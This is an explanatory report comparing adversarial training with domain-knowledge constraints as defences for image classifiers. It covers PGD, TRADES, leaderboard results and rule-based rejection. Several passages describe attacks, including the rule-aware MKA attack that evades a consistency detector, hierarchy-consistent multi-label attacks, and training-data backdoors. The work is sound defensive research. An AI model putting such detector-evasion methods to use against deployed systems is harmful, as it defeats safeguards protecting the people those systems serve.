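# Domain-knowledge constraints and adversarial training as sources of robustness: fair comparison and combination

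## What are adversarial training and knowledge constraints?

Adversarial training and knowledge constraints are two ways of making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to its input. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs changed in this way. Knowledge constraints hold the model to known facts about the domain, such as that a stop sign is an octagon. Someone choosing between them needs to know which gives more protection, and whether using both gives more than using one.

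A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. A neural network computes these probabilities from the input using a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.11 when the correct label gets 0.9 and about 2.3 when it gets 0.1.

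An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) reproduces one of the first known cases. Faint noise added to a photograph of a truck left it looking the same to a person, but the image classifier AlexNet labelled it an ostrich with high confidence.

### What an attacker may do

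Measuring robustness requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and by how much. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or attack a substitute and hope that the attack also works on the original.

The "how much" is the perturbation budget, written ε, and it means nothing without a distance to measure it by. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write L-infinity budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value in the picture by up to 8 levels: a value of 120 may end up anywhere between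 112 and 128. (Some older papers write the same budget as ε = 8.)

The two distances permit different attacks. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8 levels produces an L2 length of about 1.74 on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, which is more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that is standard for this dataset. An attacker with that L2 budget could change every value by about 2.3 levels, or change a single value by half its range.

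A toy example shows how small input changes can flip a classifier's answer. The classifier takes three inputs between 0 and 1, computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, and answers "stop sign" whenever s is positive. For a real stop sign with inputs 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05, the score is 0.15, so the answer is right. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lowers the first and third inputs by that amount and raises the second by the same amount. The score drops by 0.031 × (2 + 3 + 1), or about 0.19, to about −0.04. The answer flips, although no input moved by more than about 3% of its range. The effects of the small changes add up, and a photograph has thousands of inputs that an attacker can change.

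Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

### How adversarial training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work builds on. They wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

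$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change that increases the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible, on average over the data.

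Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Every value moves a fixed step α in its own bad direction. If a value has now strayed further than ε from where it began, the projection Π pulls it back to the limit:

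$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

One large step would be enough in the toy classifier, because the gradient's signs never change. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the attack takes several small steps. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels. Seven such steps could move a value by 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep it within the budget.

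After the last step of the attack, the trainer pairs the attacked image with its original, correct label and updates the weights as in ordinary training. The next batch is attacked afresh using the new weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, guarantees that the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for improving the min-max objective, provided the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for deep networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the experimental finding that the attacked loss still fell steadily.

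Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because of its inner loop. Each attack step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is roughly the work of an ordinary training step. Seven attack steps plus the weight update therefore take about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and ten steps plus the update take about eleven times as much.

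Training with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε and needs less computation than PGD, failed for large ε. The networks learned to handle only the narrow set of images this attack produces and showed no robustness against PGD. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that a model robust to PGD would resist any attack that uses only gradients. The evidence is decent, but it cannot rule out rare points with much higher loss that gradient methods miss.

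Their CIFAR-10 results also show how much robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. The same trained network scored 87.3% on clean images. With ε held fixed, it scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, and 64.2% when the attacker had to build the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy.

### TRADES and its dial

In the Mądry objective the model trains only on attacked images. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed a variant in 2019, TRADES, that splits the goal in two:

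$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the clean image x and the attacked image x′, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The inner attack now searches for the permitted change that moves the prediction most, rather than specifically for a wrong label.

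The parameter β (1/λ in the original paper) sets the weight of the divergence term relative to the clean loss. Suppose a two-class model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 1, the total is 0.33, and a third of it comes from the clean loss. With β = 6, the total is 1.46, and nearly all of it comes from the divergence term, so training will sacrifice some clean accuracy to make the output more stable. Two TRADES models with different values of β therefore count as different defences in a comparison.

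### How good adversarial training is in 2026

The usual reference is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It also lists each model's best known robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack result if someone has found a stronger attack on that model. The table gives the leading entries for the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has a thousand classes and much larger photographs.

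| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which took them from the leaderboard for a survey of the 186 adversarially trained models listed there. MeanSparse is an extra operation added to a finished model, and AutoAttack seems to overestimate its robustness. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but RobustBench lists a stronger attack that lowers the score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, its score on RobustBench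 likewise falls from 44.78% to 42.25%. Its 62.12% on ImageNet is also an AutoAttack score, and may be a couple of points too high.

Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so more current results have to come from elsewhere. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is slightly less robust than the leader but more accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy after pre-training on about a billion images, with only two or three attack steps to limit computation. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% robust accuracy. These last two results should be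 compared with the 62.12% only at the same perturbation budget ε, because robust accuracy changes steeply with ε. For example, the CIFAR-10 model from Huang, Chen and Lin scores 72.03% at 8/255 and 91.74% at 2/255.

This is a large advance on the 45.8% of 2017, and the true gain is if anything larger, because AutoAttack is a harder test than twenty-step PGD. Much of the gain came from data. Adversarially trained models suffer from robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images falls late in training even as the training loss keeps improving. The best remedy so far is to train on many synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a WideResNet trained without synthetic images reached 55.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A similar network reached 63.35% with one million synthetic images and, after longer training, 67.31%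 with twenty million. The leaderboard's top model used 300 million. A white-box attacker can still make that model misclassify more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images.

### What a knowledge constraint is

A knowledge constraint is a rule, known in advance about the domain, that a model's outputs, structure or inputs must respect. The standard example is that every stop sign is an octagon and, where road authorities reserve the octagon for stop signs, every octagonal road sign is a stop sign. Suppose one part of a system identifies the sign and another identifies its shape. If an attacker alters a stop sign so that the first part outputs "speed limit" but the second still outputs "octagon", the two outputs break the rule, which is evidence of an error. To avoid detection this way, the attacker has to change both outputs so that together they satisfy the rule.

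The idea depends heavily on that second part. The rule about octagons is true, but the system applies it to its own estimate of the shape, which comes from the same altered pixels. If one perturbation fools both parts, the answer satisfies the rule but is still wrong.

Such knowledge can take many forms. Mumuni and Mumuni list equations, knowledge graphs (networks of facts such as "a wheel is part of a car"), symbolic logic and probabilistic relationships. They also include the knowledge implicit in large pre-trained models. For robustness, the form matters less than where the knowledge enters the system, which can happen at four points.

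Knowledge can enter through the training loss, as a penalty for breaking a rule such as "stop signs are octagons". The total loss is then the ordinary loss plus λ times the violation, where λ sets the weight of the rule. If the model gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 and "octagon" only 0.2, a simple measure of the violation is the difference, 0.7, and with λ = 0.5 the loss rises by 0.35. Training then pushes the two outputs into agreement. The penalty applies only during training, so nothing checks the rule on new inputs, and a model that learned to satisfy it on clean images may well break it on attacked ones.

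A reasoning step applied to the network's outputs checks the rule on every new input. Suppose that, for an attacked image of a stop sign, the sign classifier gives 0.3 to "stop sign" and 0.7 to "speed limit", while the shape classifier gives 0.95 to "octagon" and 0.05 to "circle". Only two combinations are consistent with the rules of the road: an octagonal stop sign, with weight 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and a circular speed limit, with weight 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. After rescaling, "stop sign" has a probability of 0.89, so the rule corrects the error. A more cautious design could use rejection instead, declining to classify an input when the sign and shape predictions disagree. But if the attacker also lowers "octagon" to 0.2, the same calculation gives "stop sign" only about 0.10, and the reasoning step makes the system more confident in the wrong answer than the sign classifier was alone.

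The third way to add knowledge is through the labels or the architecture. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, had annotators outline the parts of objects in 100 images for each of ImageNet's thousand categories. For many categories, the list of parts came from the public knowledge base Wikidata, which lists a hammer's parts as a handle, a striker and a hammerhead. A network trained to find parts as well as name objects learns the rule "a hammer has a handle" without anyone writing it as a formula. An earlier model, ROCK, goes further by building the knowledge into its structure. It first segments the image into parts and then predicts the category from those parts. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a more literal version, the logical neural network, in which each neuron corresponds to a logical statement.

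Finally, knowledge can define the set of valid inputs. In a loan application, the monthly instalment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so an attacker who changes one of these without adjusting the others produces a record that no bank would accept. Such a rule restricts the attacker rather than the model, and the inner maximum in the min-max objective runs only over changes that fit the budget and leave a valid record. Photographs have few such constraints, since almost any small change to the pixels gives another possible photograph.

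Some methods are hard to classify under this definition. Huang and colleagues added a term to the adversarial training loss that rewards a classifier for having internal features similar to those of a diffusion model. This report treats the method as an improvement to adversarial training because nobody can state the rule involved, as the definition requires. However, the method does seem to add knowledge through the loss, and it would count under Mumuni and Mumuni's broad heading of implicit knowledge.

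### Why the two are hard to compare

Adversarial training requires choosing a distance measure, a maximum perturbation size ε and an attack in advance, and it then optimises the model for that choice. The rule that stop signs are octagonal doesn't depend on any of these choices. It stays the same whether the attacker uses L2 perturbations, stickers or spray paint, though how much it helps against each has to be tested.

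Adversarial training can give some protection against attacks it did not include, so Mumuni and Mumuni go too far in arguing that such defences work only against the adversaries they were trained on. The network of Mądry and colleagues was trained on seven-step PGD alone and kept 46.8% accuracy under a PGD attack with a different loss function, about the same as under twenty-step PGD. Some protection even carries over to another distance measure. The best CIFAR-10 model of Huang and colleagues was trained only on L-infinity attacks and kept 73.68% accuracy against L2 attacks of size 0.5. Models prepared for that L2 threat can do much better. Those that RobustBench lists for it average 76.36%, by Bunzel's count, and the best scores 87.28%.

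The choice of test can therefore decide which method wins. Adversarial training has an advantage when the test uses the same attack, distance and budget as the training, but rules may do better against an attack that the training did not include, so a researcher who favours either method can find a reasonable-looking test on which it wins. The result also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack on an adversarially trained network already targets the whole defence. In a rule-based system, an attack on the network alone does not target the rule, so testing the whole defence requires an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the rule.

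The RobustBench leaderboard does not settle the question either. It excludes defences that run an optimisation loop or use randomness during classification, because adaptive attacks have so often broken them, and the models it ranks rely on adversarial training. A reasoning step that searches for the most probable consistent answer may well count as such a loop. That kind of knowledge constraint has no standard score to compare with the 73.71%, so the evidence has to come from individually designed experiments, each with its own attacker.

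## Can rules about which labels go together expose an attack?

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) ran one such experiment in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*. Their multi-label classifiers can give one photograph several labels at once, such as "cat" and "animal". Each label has its own score between 0 and 1, and nothing in the network forces the scores to agree, so an attack can leave them in conflict, as in the stop-sign example. Melacci and colleagues used rules about labels as a penalty during training and as a check on each new image, rejecting images that broke the rules too badly. They tested these two uses separately and together, and also against an attacker who knew the rules.

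### How a rule becomes a number

A logical rule is either true or false, but training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's scores. Fuzzy logic provides one by letting truth take any value from 0 to 1. It replaces "and" with a function called a t-norm. Melacci and colleagues chose the product t-norm, under which "A and B" has the truth value a × b, where a and b are the truth values of A and B. "Not A" has the truth value 1 − a. *Multitask Kernel-based Learning with Logic Constraints* (2024) shows how the definition of "or" follows from these two. "A or B" is false only when both A and B are false, so its truth value is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

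The rule "cat implies animal" fails only when something is a cat and not an animal, so its violation is

$$v = f_{\text{cat}} \times (1 - f_{\text{animal}})$$

where each f is the network's score for that label. With scores of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.2 for "animal", the violation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If "animal" rises to 0.95, it drops to 0.045. Extra conditions multiply in the same way. One of the rules in the study is that whatever flies and lays eggs is a bird (true of the animals in the dataset, though not of insects), and its violation is the "flies" score times the "lays eggs" score times one minus the "bird" score.

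*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) collects the formulas for other t-norms. With these, the same two scores give a violation of 0.70 under the Łukasiewicz t-norm, which takes the difference between the scores, and 0.80 under Gödel's, which uses the minimum. The t-norms differ more in which scores training changes. Under the product rule, the slope is 0.9 for "animal" and 0.8 for "cat", so training raises "animal" and lowers "cat" at a similar rate. Under Gödel's, training only raises "animal".

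Even the product rule can push much harder on one label than on the other. Most images do not show a cat, and if the "cat" and "animal" scores are both 0.1, the slope is 0.9 for "cat" and only 0.1 for "animal", so training mostly pushes "cat" further down. van Krieken and colleagues found a strong imbalance of this kind between the "if" and "then" parts of rules, and judged many of the standard operators highly unsuitable for training. Methods also differ in how they turn the truth value into a loss. *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning* (2019) shows that taking minus the logarithm of the truth value, under the product t-norm, gives a generalisation of cross-entropy. Melacci and colleagues subtract the truth value from 1, so each rule contributes at most 1 to the loss before weighting.

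An "if–then" rule also has a loophole, because it counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. A network or an attacker can satisfy "cat implies animal" by switching "cat" off. Melacci and colleagues therefore added rules requiring at least one label to be on, and weighted the rule that forces a choice among the main labels ten times as heavily as the others.

### Training with the rules and rejecting with them

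The training loss is again the ordinary loss plus λ times the violation, now summed over all the rules and averaged over the images:

$$\min_W\; L_{\text{sup}}(W) + \lambda\,\varphi(W), \qquad \varphi(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{h}\mu_h\, v_h(x_j)$$

Here W denotes the network's weights, L_sup the loss on labelled images, v_h(x_j) the violation of rule h on image j, and μ_h the importance of that rule. Computing a violation requires only the network's scores, so the penalty also works on unlabelled images. It adds information there because complete labels would already reflect the rules. Melacci and colleagues chose λ to maximise performance on clean images, not robustness, and the best value ranged from 0.01 to 3 across datasets.

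After training, the system computes the same sum of violations for each new image and rejects the image if the sum exceeds a threshold τ. Melacci and colleagues set τ so that the system rejected about 10% of clean validation images. The check needs no extra training and very little computation, because the network has already produced the scores.

A network trained to satisfy the rules on clean images may still violate them on attacked ones, and the check relies on this. Melacci and colleagues give an example with four labels and four rules: cats are animals, motorbikes are vehicles, no vehicle is an animal, and at least one label must apply. The table uses invented scores to show how the sum behaves when every rule has equal weight.

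| Image | Cat | Animal | Motorbike | Vehicle | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean motorbike | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Attacked, rules ignored | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Attacked, rules respected | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

A threshold of 0.3 accepts the clean motorbike and catches the attack that ignores the rules, but it misses the attack that moves all four scores together.

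Detection fails when the label functions are what Melacci and colleagues call "strongly paired", meaning that the average violation of the rules is nearly the same on points scattered just outside the training distribution as on the training data. The labels then keep agreeing with one another however the attacker changes the image, so no threshold can separate attacked images from clean ones. This is hard to predict because it depends on what the network learns.

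This puts the two uses of the rules in some tension. A network that satisfied the rules on every input would never produce the inconsistencies that the check is meant to detect. Teso (2019), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, gives a small example with a rule that the system cannot break. The system reads two handwritten digits that must add up to 5. The true digits are 1 and 4, but the second is nearly illegible. An attacker alters only the first image, so that it reads as a 2. Without the rule, the system outputs 2 and 4, which is one mistake, and the wrong sum reveals the attack. With the rule built in, it outputs 2 and 3 with a probability of about 0.9, so both digits are wrong but the sum no longer reveals the attack. A soft penalty discourages violations without ruling them out, and Melacci and colleagues cite this example when explaining why they prefer one.

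### The experiments

The study used three image datasets. ANIMALS has 33 labels. Seven name the animal (albatross, cheetah, giraffe, ostrich, penguin, tiger, zebra), and the rest describe features such as hooves or black stripes. Its rules come from a textbook exercise by Patrick Winston and include "a white ungulate with black stripes is a zebra". CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and 20 broader groups, and nearly all its rules state which class belongs to which group. PASCAL-Part labels 20 kinds of object and 44 parts, with rules such as "a handlebar belongs to a bicycle or a motorbike". Only 30% of the training images had any labels, and on ANIMALS those images were missing 90% of their labels.

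Melacci and colleagues started from ResNet50, a standard image network pre-trained on ImageNet. In one version they trained only a new final layer, and in the other they also fine-tuned the last convolutional layer. The main comparisons used L2 attack budgets of 0.5 for ANIMALS and 0.03 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 budget is tiny compared with the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a 32 × 32 image, it would change each colour value by about a seventh of one level out of 255.

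Melacci and colleagues ran the four attacks that make up AutoAttack. Two of these, APGD-CE and APGD-T, are improved forms of PGD. APGD-CE raises the cross-entropy loss, while APGD-T targets particular wrong classes one after another. None of the four uses the rules, so they built a fifth attack, MKA, that does. MKA picks the correct label with the lowest score and the wrong label with the highest, since these are the easiest to flip, and pushes them across the decision boundary. At the same time, it minimises the total rule violation, using the same formula as the defence. In one example, MKA first made the classifier label an albatross as an ostrich, which raised the violation above the threshold. It then used its remaining steps to reduce the violation until the check accepted the image.

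The table shows the fine-tuned network's accuracy on ANIMALS, in percent. The last column is for a black-box version of MKA, which Melacci and colleagues built on a substitute network and without the rules.

| Defence | Clean | APGD-T | APGD-CE | MKA, knows the rules | MKA, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 12.9 | 21.9 | 25.6 | 51.2 |
| Rules in training | 99.1 | 18.0 | 51.1 | 31.7 | 76.7 |
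| Rules for rejection | 92.7 | 90.0 | 36.8 | 39.3 | 88.9 |
| Rules for both | 93.2 | 97.3 | 66.6 | 60.7 | 98.3 |
| Neural Rejection | 98.6 | 87.3 | 38.3 | 37.3 | 91.0 |

Under APGD-T, training with the rules raises accuracy only from 12.9% to 18.0%. Adding rejection takes it to 97.3%, but that attack makes no attempt to pass the check. Against MKA, which does, the same system scores 60.7%. Rejection also costs something when nobody is attacking, since clean accuracy falls from 99.1% to 93.2%. (Melacci and colleagues count a rejected image as a success if it was attacked and as an error if it was clean, which is how a system can score higher under attack than without one.)

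The two uses of the rules work better together on this dataset, despite the tension between them. Against MKA, rules in training add 6.1 points and rules for rejection add 13.7, but together they add 35.1. This is probably because training with the rules cut the average violation on clean test images from 0.38 to 0.09, so the threshold that rejects 10% of clean images can be much lower. An attack must then violate the rules less to avoid rejection.

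Even 60.7% is probably too high. AutoAttack normally counts an image as robust only if it survives all of its attacks, but these results list each attack separately, and the combined figure can't be higher than the lowest of them. APGD-CE, which ignores the rules, was also a stronger attack than MKA on four of the five networks with rule-based rejection that Melacci and colleagues tested on ANIMALS. On the network with a new final layer, trained with the rules, the result was 47.8% under APGD-CE and 56.8% under MKA. Unlike MKA, APGD-CE restarts several times and adapts its step size. An attack that combined this better search with MKA's violation term would probably beat both, but the study does not include one.

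Melacci and colleagues explain that APGD-CE succeeds because it finds images that the network misclassifies with great confidence, in regions where the labels are strongly paired. When the attack makes the network very confident that a zebra is a tiger, the labels connected with tigers seem to follow without the attacker having to plan it. FAB-T instead looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. This leaves the other labels as they were, so the rules catch it almost every time.

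The rules helped less on CIFAR-100. With rules in both roles, accuracy under MKA rose from 29.0% to 37.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 59.4% to 56.7%. When Melacci and colleagues inspected the misclassified images, they often found a wrong class together with its matching group, such as "shark" with "fish", which satisfies the rules. Under a plain hierarchy, the attacker has few labels to change together, while the ANIMALS rules connect each animal to several features. On PASCAL-Part, the check worked better on networks that had not been trained with the rules. Small parts are hard to recognise, and Melacci and colleagues think false detections of parts spoiled the training.

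The rival defence in the table, Neural Rejection, needs no rules. It replaces the final layer with a classifier whose scores fall as an image moves away from the training examples, and rejects images with low scores. Against MKA on the fine-tuned ANIMALS network, it scored 37.3%, compared with 60.7% for the full rule-based system, but it did not reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it scored 36.5%, compared with 37.6%. It also beat every rule-based system on ANIMALS under APGD-CE when only the final layer was new. Where the rules did better, one drawback was a higher rate of false alarms.

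### Missing and wrong rules

Nobody can expect a complete and correct list of rules for a real problem, so Melacci and colleagues repeated the ANIMALS experiment with flawed rule sets. They first removed every rule that mentions mammals, every rule that mentions birds, or both. Against a black-box attacker, detection improved with more rules, and even the smallest set was better than no check. Against a white-box attacker who knew the rules, the number of rules made little difference and showed no clear trend. This suggests that writing more rules of the same kind would do little to stop an informed attacker.

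They then corrupted the list of only 16 "if–then" rules in three ways. They altered four rules, so that, for instance, feathers implied "mammal". They added four false rules, such as "whatever flies is a mammal". They also loosened the conclusions of four rules, so that a white ungulate with black stripes could be a zebra or a tiger.

Training on corrupted rules lowered accuracy, because the rules contradicted some of the labels. Rejection still helped in the black-box tests, because the check adds up the violations of all the rules, so the correct ones partly compensate for the false ones. Of the three kinds of corrupted rules, the loosened ones did the most harm, although they are the only kind that never contradicts a correct label. They permit exactly the confusions between animals that an attacker wants to cause. It was also better to use corrupted rules only for rejection, not for training.

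### Attacks that keep the labels consistent

MKA treats consistency as one term in a sum, whereas the attacks in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) work out in advance which labels have to change. The paper takes its rules from WordNet, a public database of English words that records, for example, that a bicycle is a wheeled vehicle. The paper's detector raises an alarm if a general label such as "vehicle" is on while every more specific label under it is off. To remove "bicycle" without triggering the alarm, the attack searches the hierarchy for the smallest set of labels that must change too. If the image contains no other vehicle, "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" must be switched off as well. The attack then switches off the whole set and leaves all other labels, such as "person", unchanged.

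On three networks and two datasets, with an L-infinity budget of 0.004 (about one level out of 255), the detector caught between 37% and 95% of the attacks that ignored the hierarchy but none of the attacks that followed it. The attacks that followed it still succeeded on 93% to 100% of the images. At least for rules of this kind, staying consistent with them barely reduced the attacker's success.

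Changing some labels without disturbing the others is harder when there are thousands of them, because the change that removes "bicycle" often affects "person" too. Mahmood and Elhamifar address this in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024) with a projection. At each step, their attack computes the direction that best changes the target labels and subtracts the part that would affect the rest. The method scales to the 9,600 labels of the OpenImages dataset. On one network trained on NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs, a simple attack on a single label succeeded on 99.7% of images with a budget of 0.01, but left consistent labels on only 43.5%. The new attack succeeded on 99.2% and left consistent labels on 95.8%. On the smaller PASCAL-VOC dataset, 75.5% of the simple attacks left consistent labels although they were not designed to, much as APGD-CE often passed the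 check on ANIMALS.

These attacks do not directly refute Melacci and colleagues, because the networks were not penalized for breaking rules during training, and the attacker used the same hierarchy as the detector. A defender with richer rules, about parts or features, might still catch an attack that is consistent only with WordNet. But the hierarchy offered no protection here, and hierarchies are the easiest kind of rule to obtain.

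Backdoor attacks show a similar limit. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who poison the training data so that a hidden trigger in an image later produces an answer of their choice. They compared ordinary networks with DeepProbLog, which passes a network's outputs through a logic program. The logic gave substantial protection when the attacker's chosen answer contradicted the rules, but this protection disappeared when the answer was compatible with them. Protection was also weak against attackers who only wanted to cause errors of any kind.

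### Would an attacker know the rules?

Melacci and colleagues accept that an informed attacker with a large enough budget can get past their defence. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, 2023), a thesis by one of the study's co-authors, reaches the same conclusion about all the detection methods it covers. Melacci and colleagues reply that in many practical settings the attacker is unlikely to have the rules, and that how hard the rules would be to infer remains an open question. The black-box column partly supports them, since MKA left accuracy at 98.3% when the attacker had neither the rules nor the network.

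However, the black-box attacker in that test had to build the attack on a substitute network and also ignored the rules, so the result can't show which handicap mattered. The missing case is an attacker who knows the rules but not the network. This may be the most realistic case, because domain knowledge is something people already have. The ANIMALS rules come from a published book, the CIFAR-100 groups come with the dataset, and WordNet is free to download. Mahmood and Elhamifar also found that their consistent attacks carried over from one network to another better than simpler ones did, although they tested this with a much larger budget of 0.1.

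The reply is stronger when the rules are private. Melacci and colleagues describe a system that shows users only the main label and keeps the feature labels internal, so an outsider who queries it never sees the scores that the check uses. Even then, the white-box results for APGD-CE suggest that secret rules would not be enough if the network leaked, since that attack worked without using any rules. Secrecy can make an attack harder, but a comparison with adversarial training should not depend on it, because the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network is measured against an attacker who is assumed to know everything.

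### The missing comparison

None of the networks in the study were adversarially trained. Melacci and colleagues compared their method with Neural Rejection because it also makes no assumptions about the attack. In an earlier version, *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?* (2020), they noted that adversarial training could be used together with the rules, and the final paper lists this combination as future work.

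It is therefore unknown whether an adversarially trained ResNet50, facing the same L2 budget of 0.5 on ANIMALS, would keep more or less than 60.7% accuracy, how much accuracy it would lose on clean images, and whether the rules would add more or less than the 35 points they added to an ordinary network. The gain could grow because adversarial training makes scores harder to move. An attacker might manage to flip "zebra" but have no budget left to adjust the scores for hooves and stripes, so the check would catch more attacks. The gain could also shrink if the few images that still fool such a network are those on which all the related labels move together, in which case the check would add very little.

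## How do you give both methods the same attacker?

For the missing comparison to be fair, the attack must have the same L2 budget of 0.5 against both ResNet50 networks and must search equally well against each. The second condition is harder to meet, because a rule-based system can make a standard attack fail without being any more robust.

### Matching the budget

Two models face the same budget only if the attacker measures perturbations with the same distance metric and on the same scale, which means on the raw image, before any rescaling inside the model. Adversarial training also uses an ε during training, which may differ from the test ε, while a model trained only with rules has no training ε.

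*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) varied the two separately on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives accuracy in percent under twenty-step PGD with three restarts. Both budgets are L-infinity distances on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean | Test ε = 0.1 | Test ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
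| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

Suppose a rule-based model kept 40% at both test budgets. It would lose to the model trained at 0.1 by 33 points when tested at 0.1, but beat it by 32 when tested at 0.2. It would lose to the model trained at 0.2 at both budgets. A win at 0.2 over a model trained at 0.1 therefore mostly reflects a badly chosen training ε. Durgule used one small network, so the drop may be less steep elsewhere, but a fair comparison still requires fixing the test budgets first and then choosing the training ε to suit them, just as λ is chosen for the rule-based method.

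Even with a sensible training ε, a score at a single test budget can favour either method. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, which shows whether the curves of two models cross and so whether their ranking depends on ε. The curve starts at clean accuracy when ε = 0, so a test with a tiny budget mostly favours the model that is better on clean images, which is rarely the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training has its greatest advantage around the training ε. Far above it, every model's accuracy is close to zero and the difference disappears.

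The curve should extend to budgets large enough that accuracy falls to chance. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey square, so no model can do better than guessing, and a higher score means that the attack has failed. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search for the smallest budget that fools the model on each image, which avoids a full run of PGD at every ε. Sorting those budgets gives the whole curve.

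### Adding an attack that the training did not include

Even if both methods face the same L-infinity budget, adversarial training is still tested on the kind of change it was trained for. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) noted in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training only on L-infinity attacks gives limited robustness under other distance metrics. One argument for knowledge constraints is that they don't depend on a distance metric, so a fair comparison needs at least one type of attack that the adversarial training did not include.

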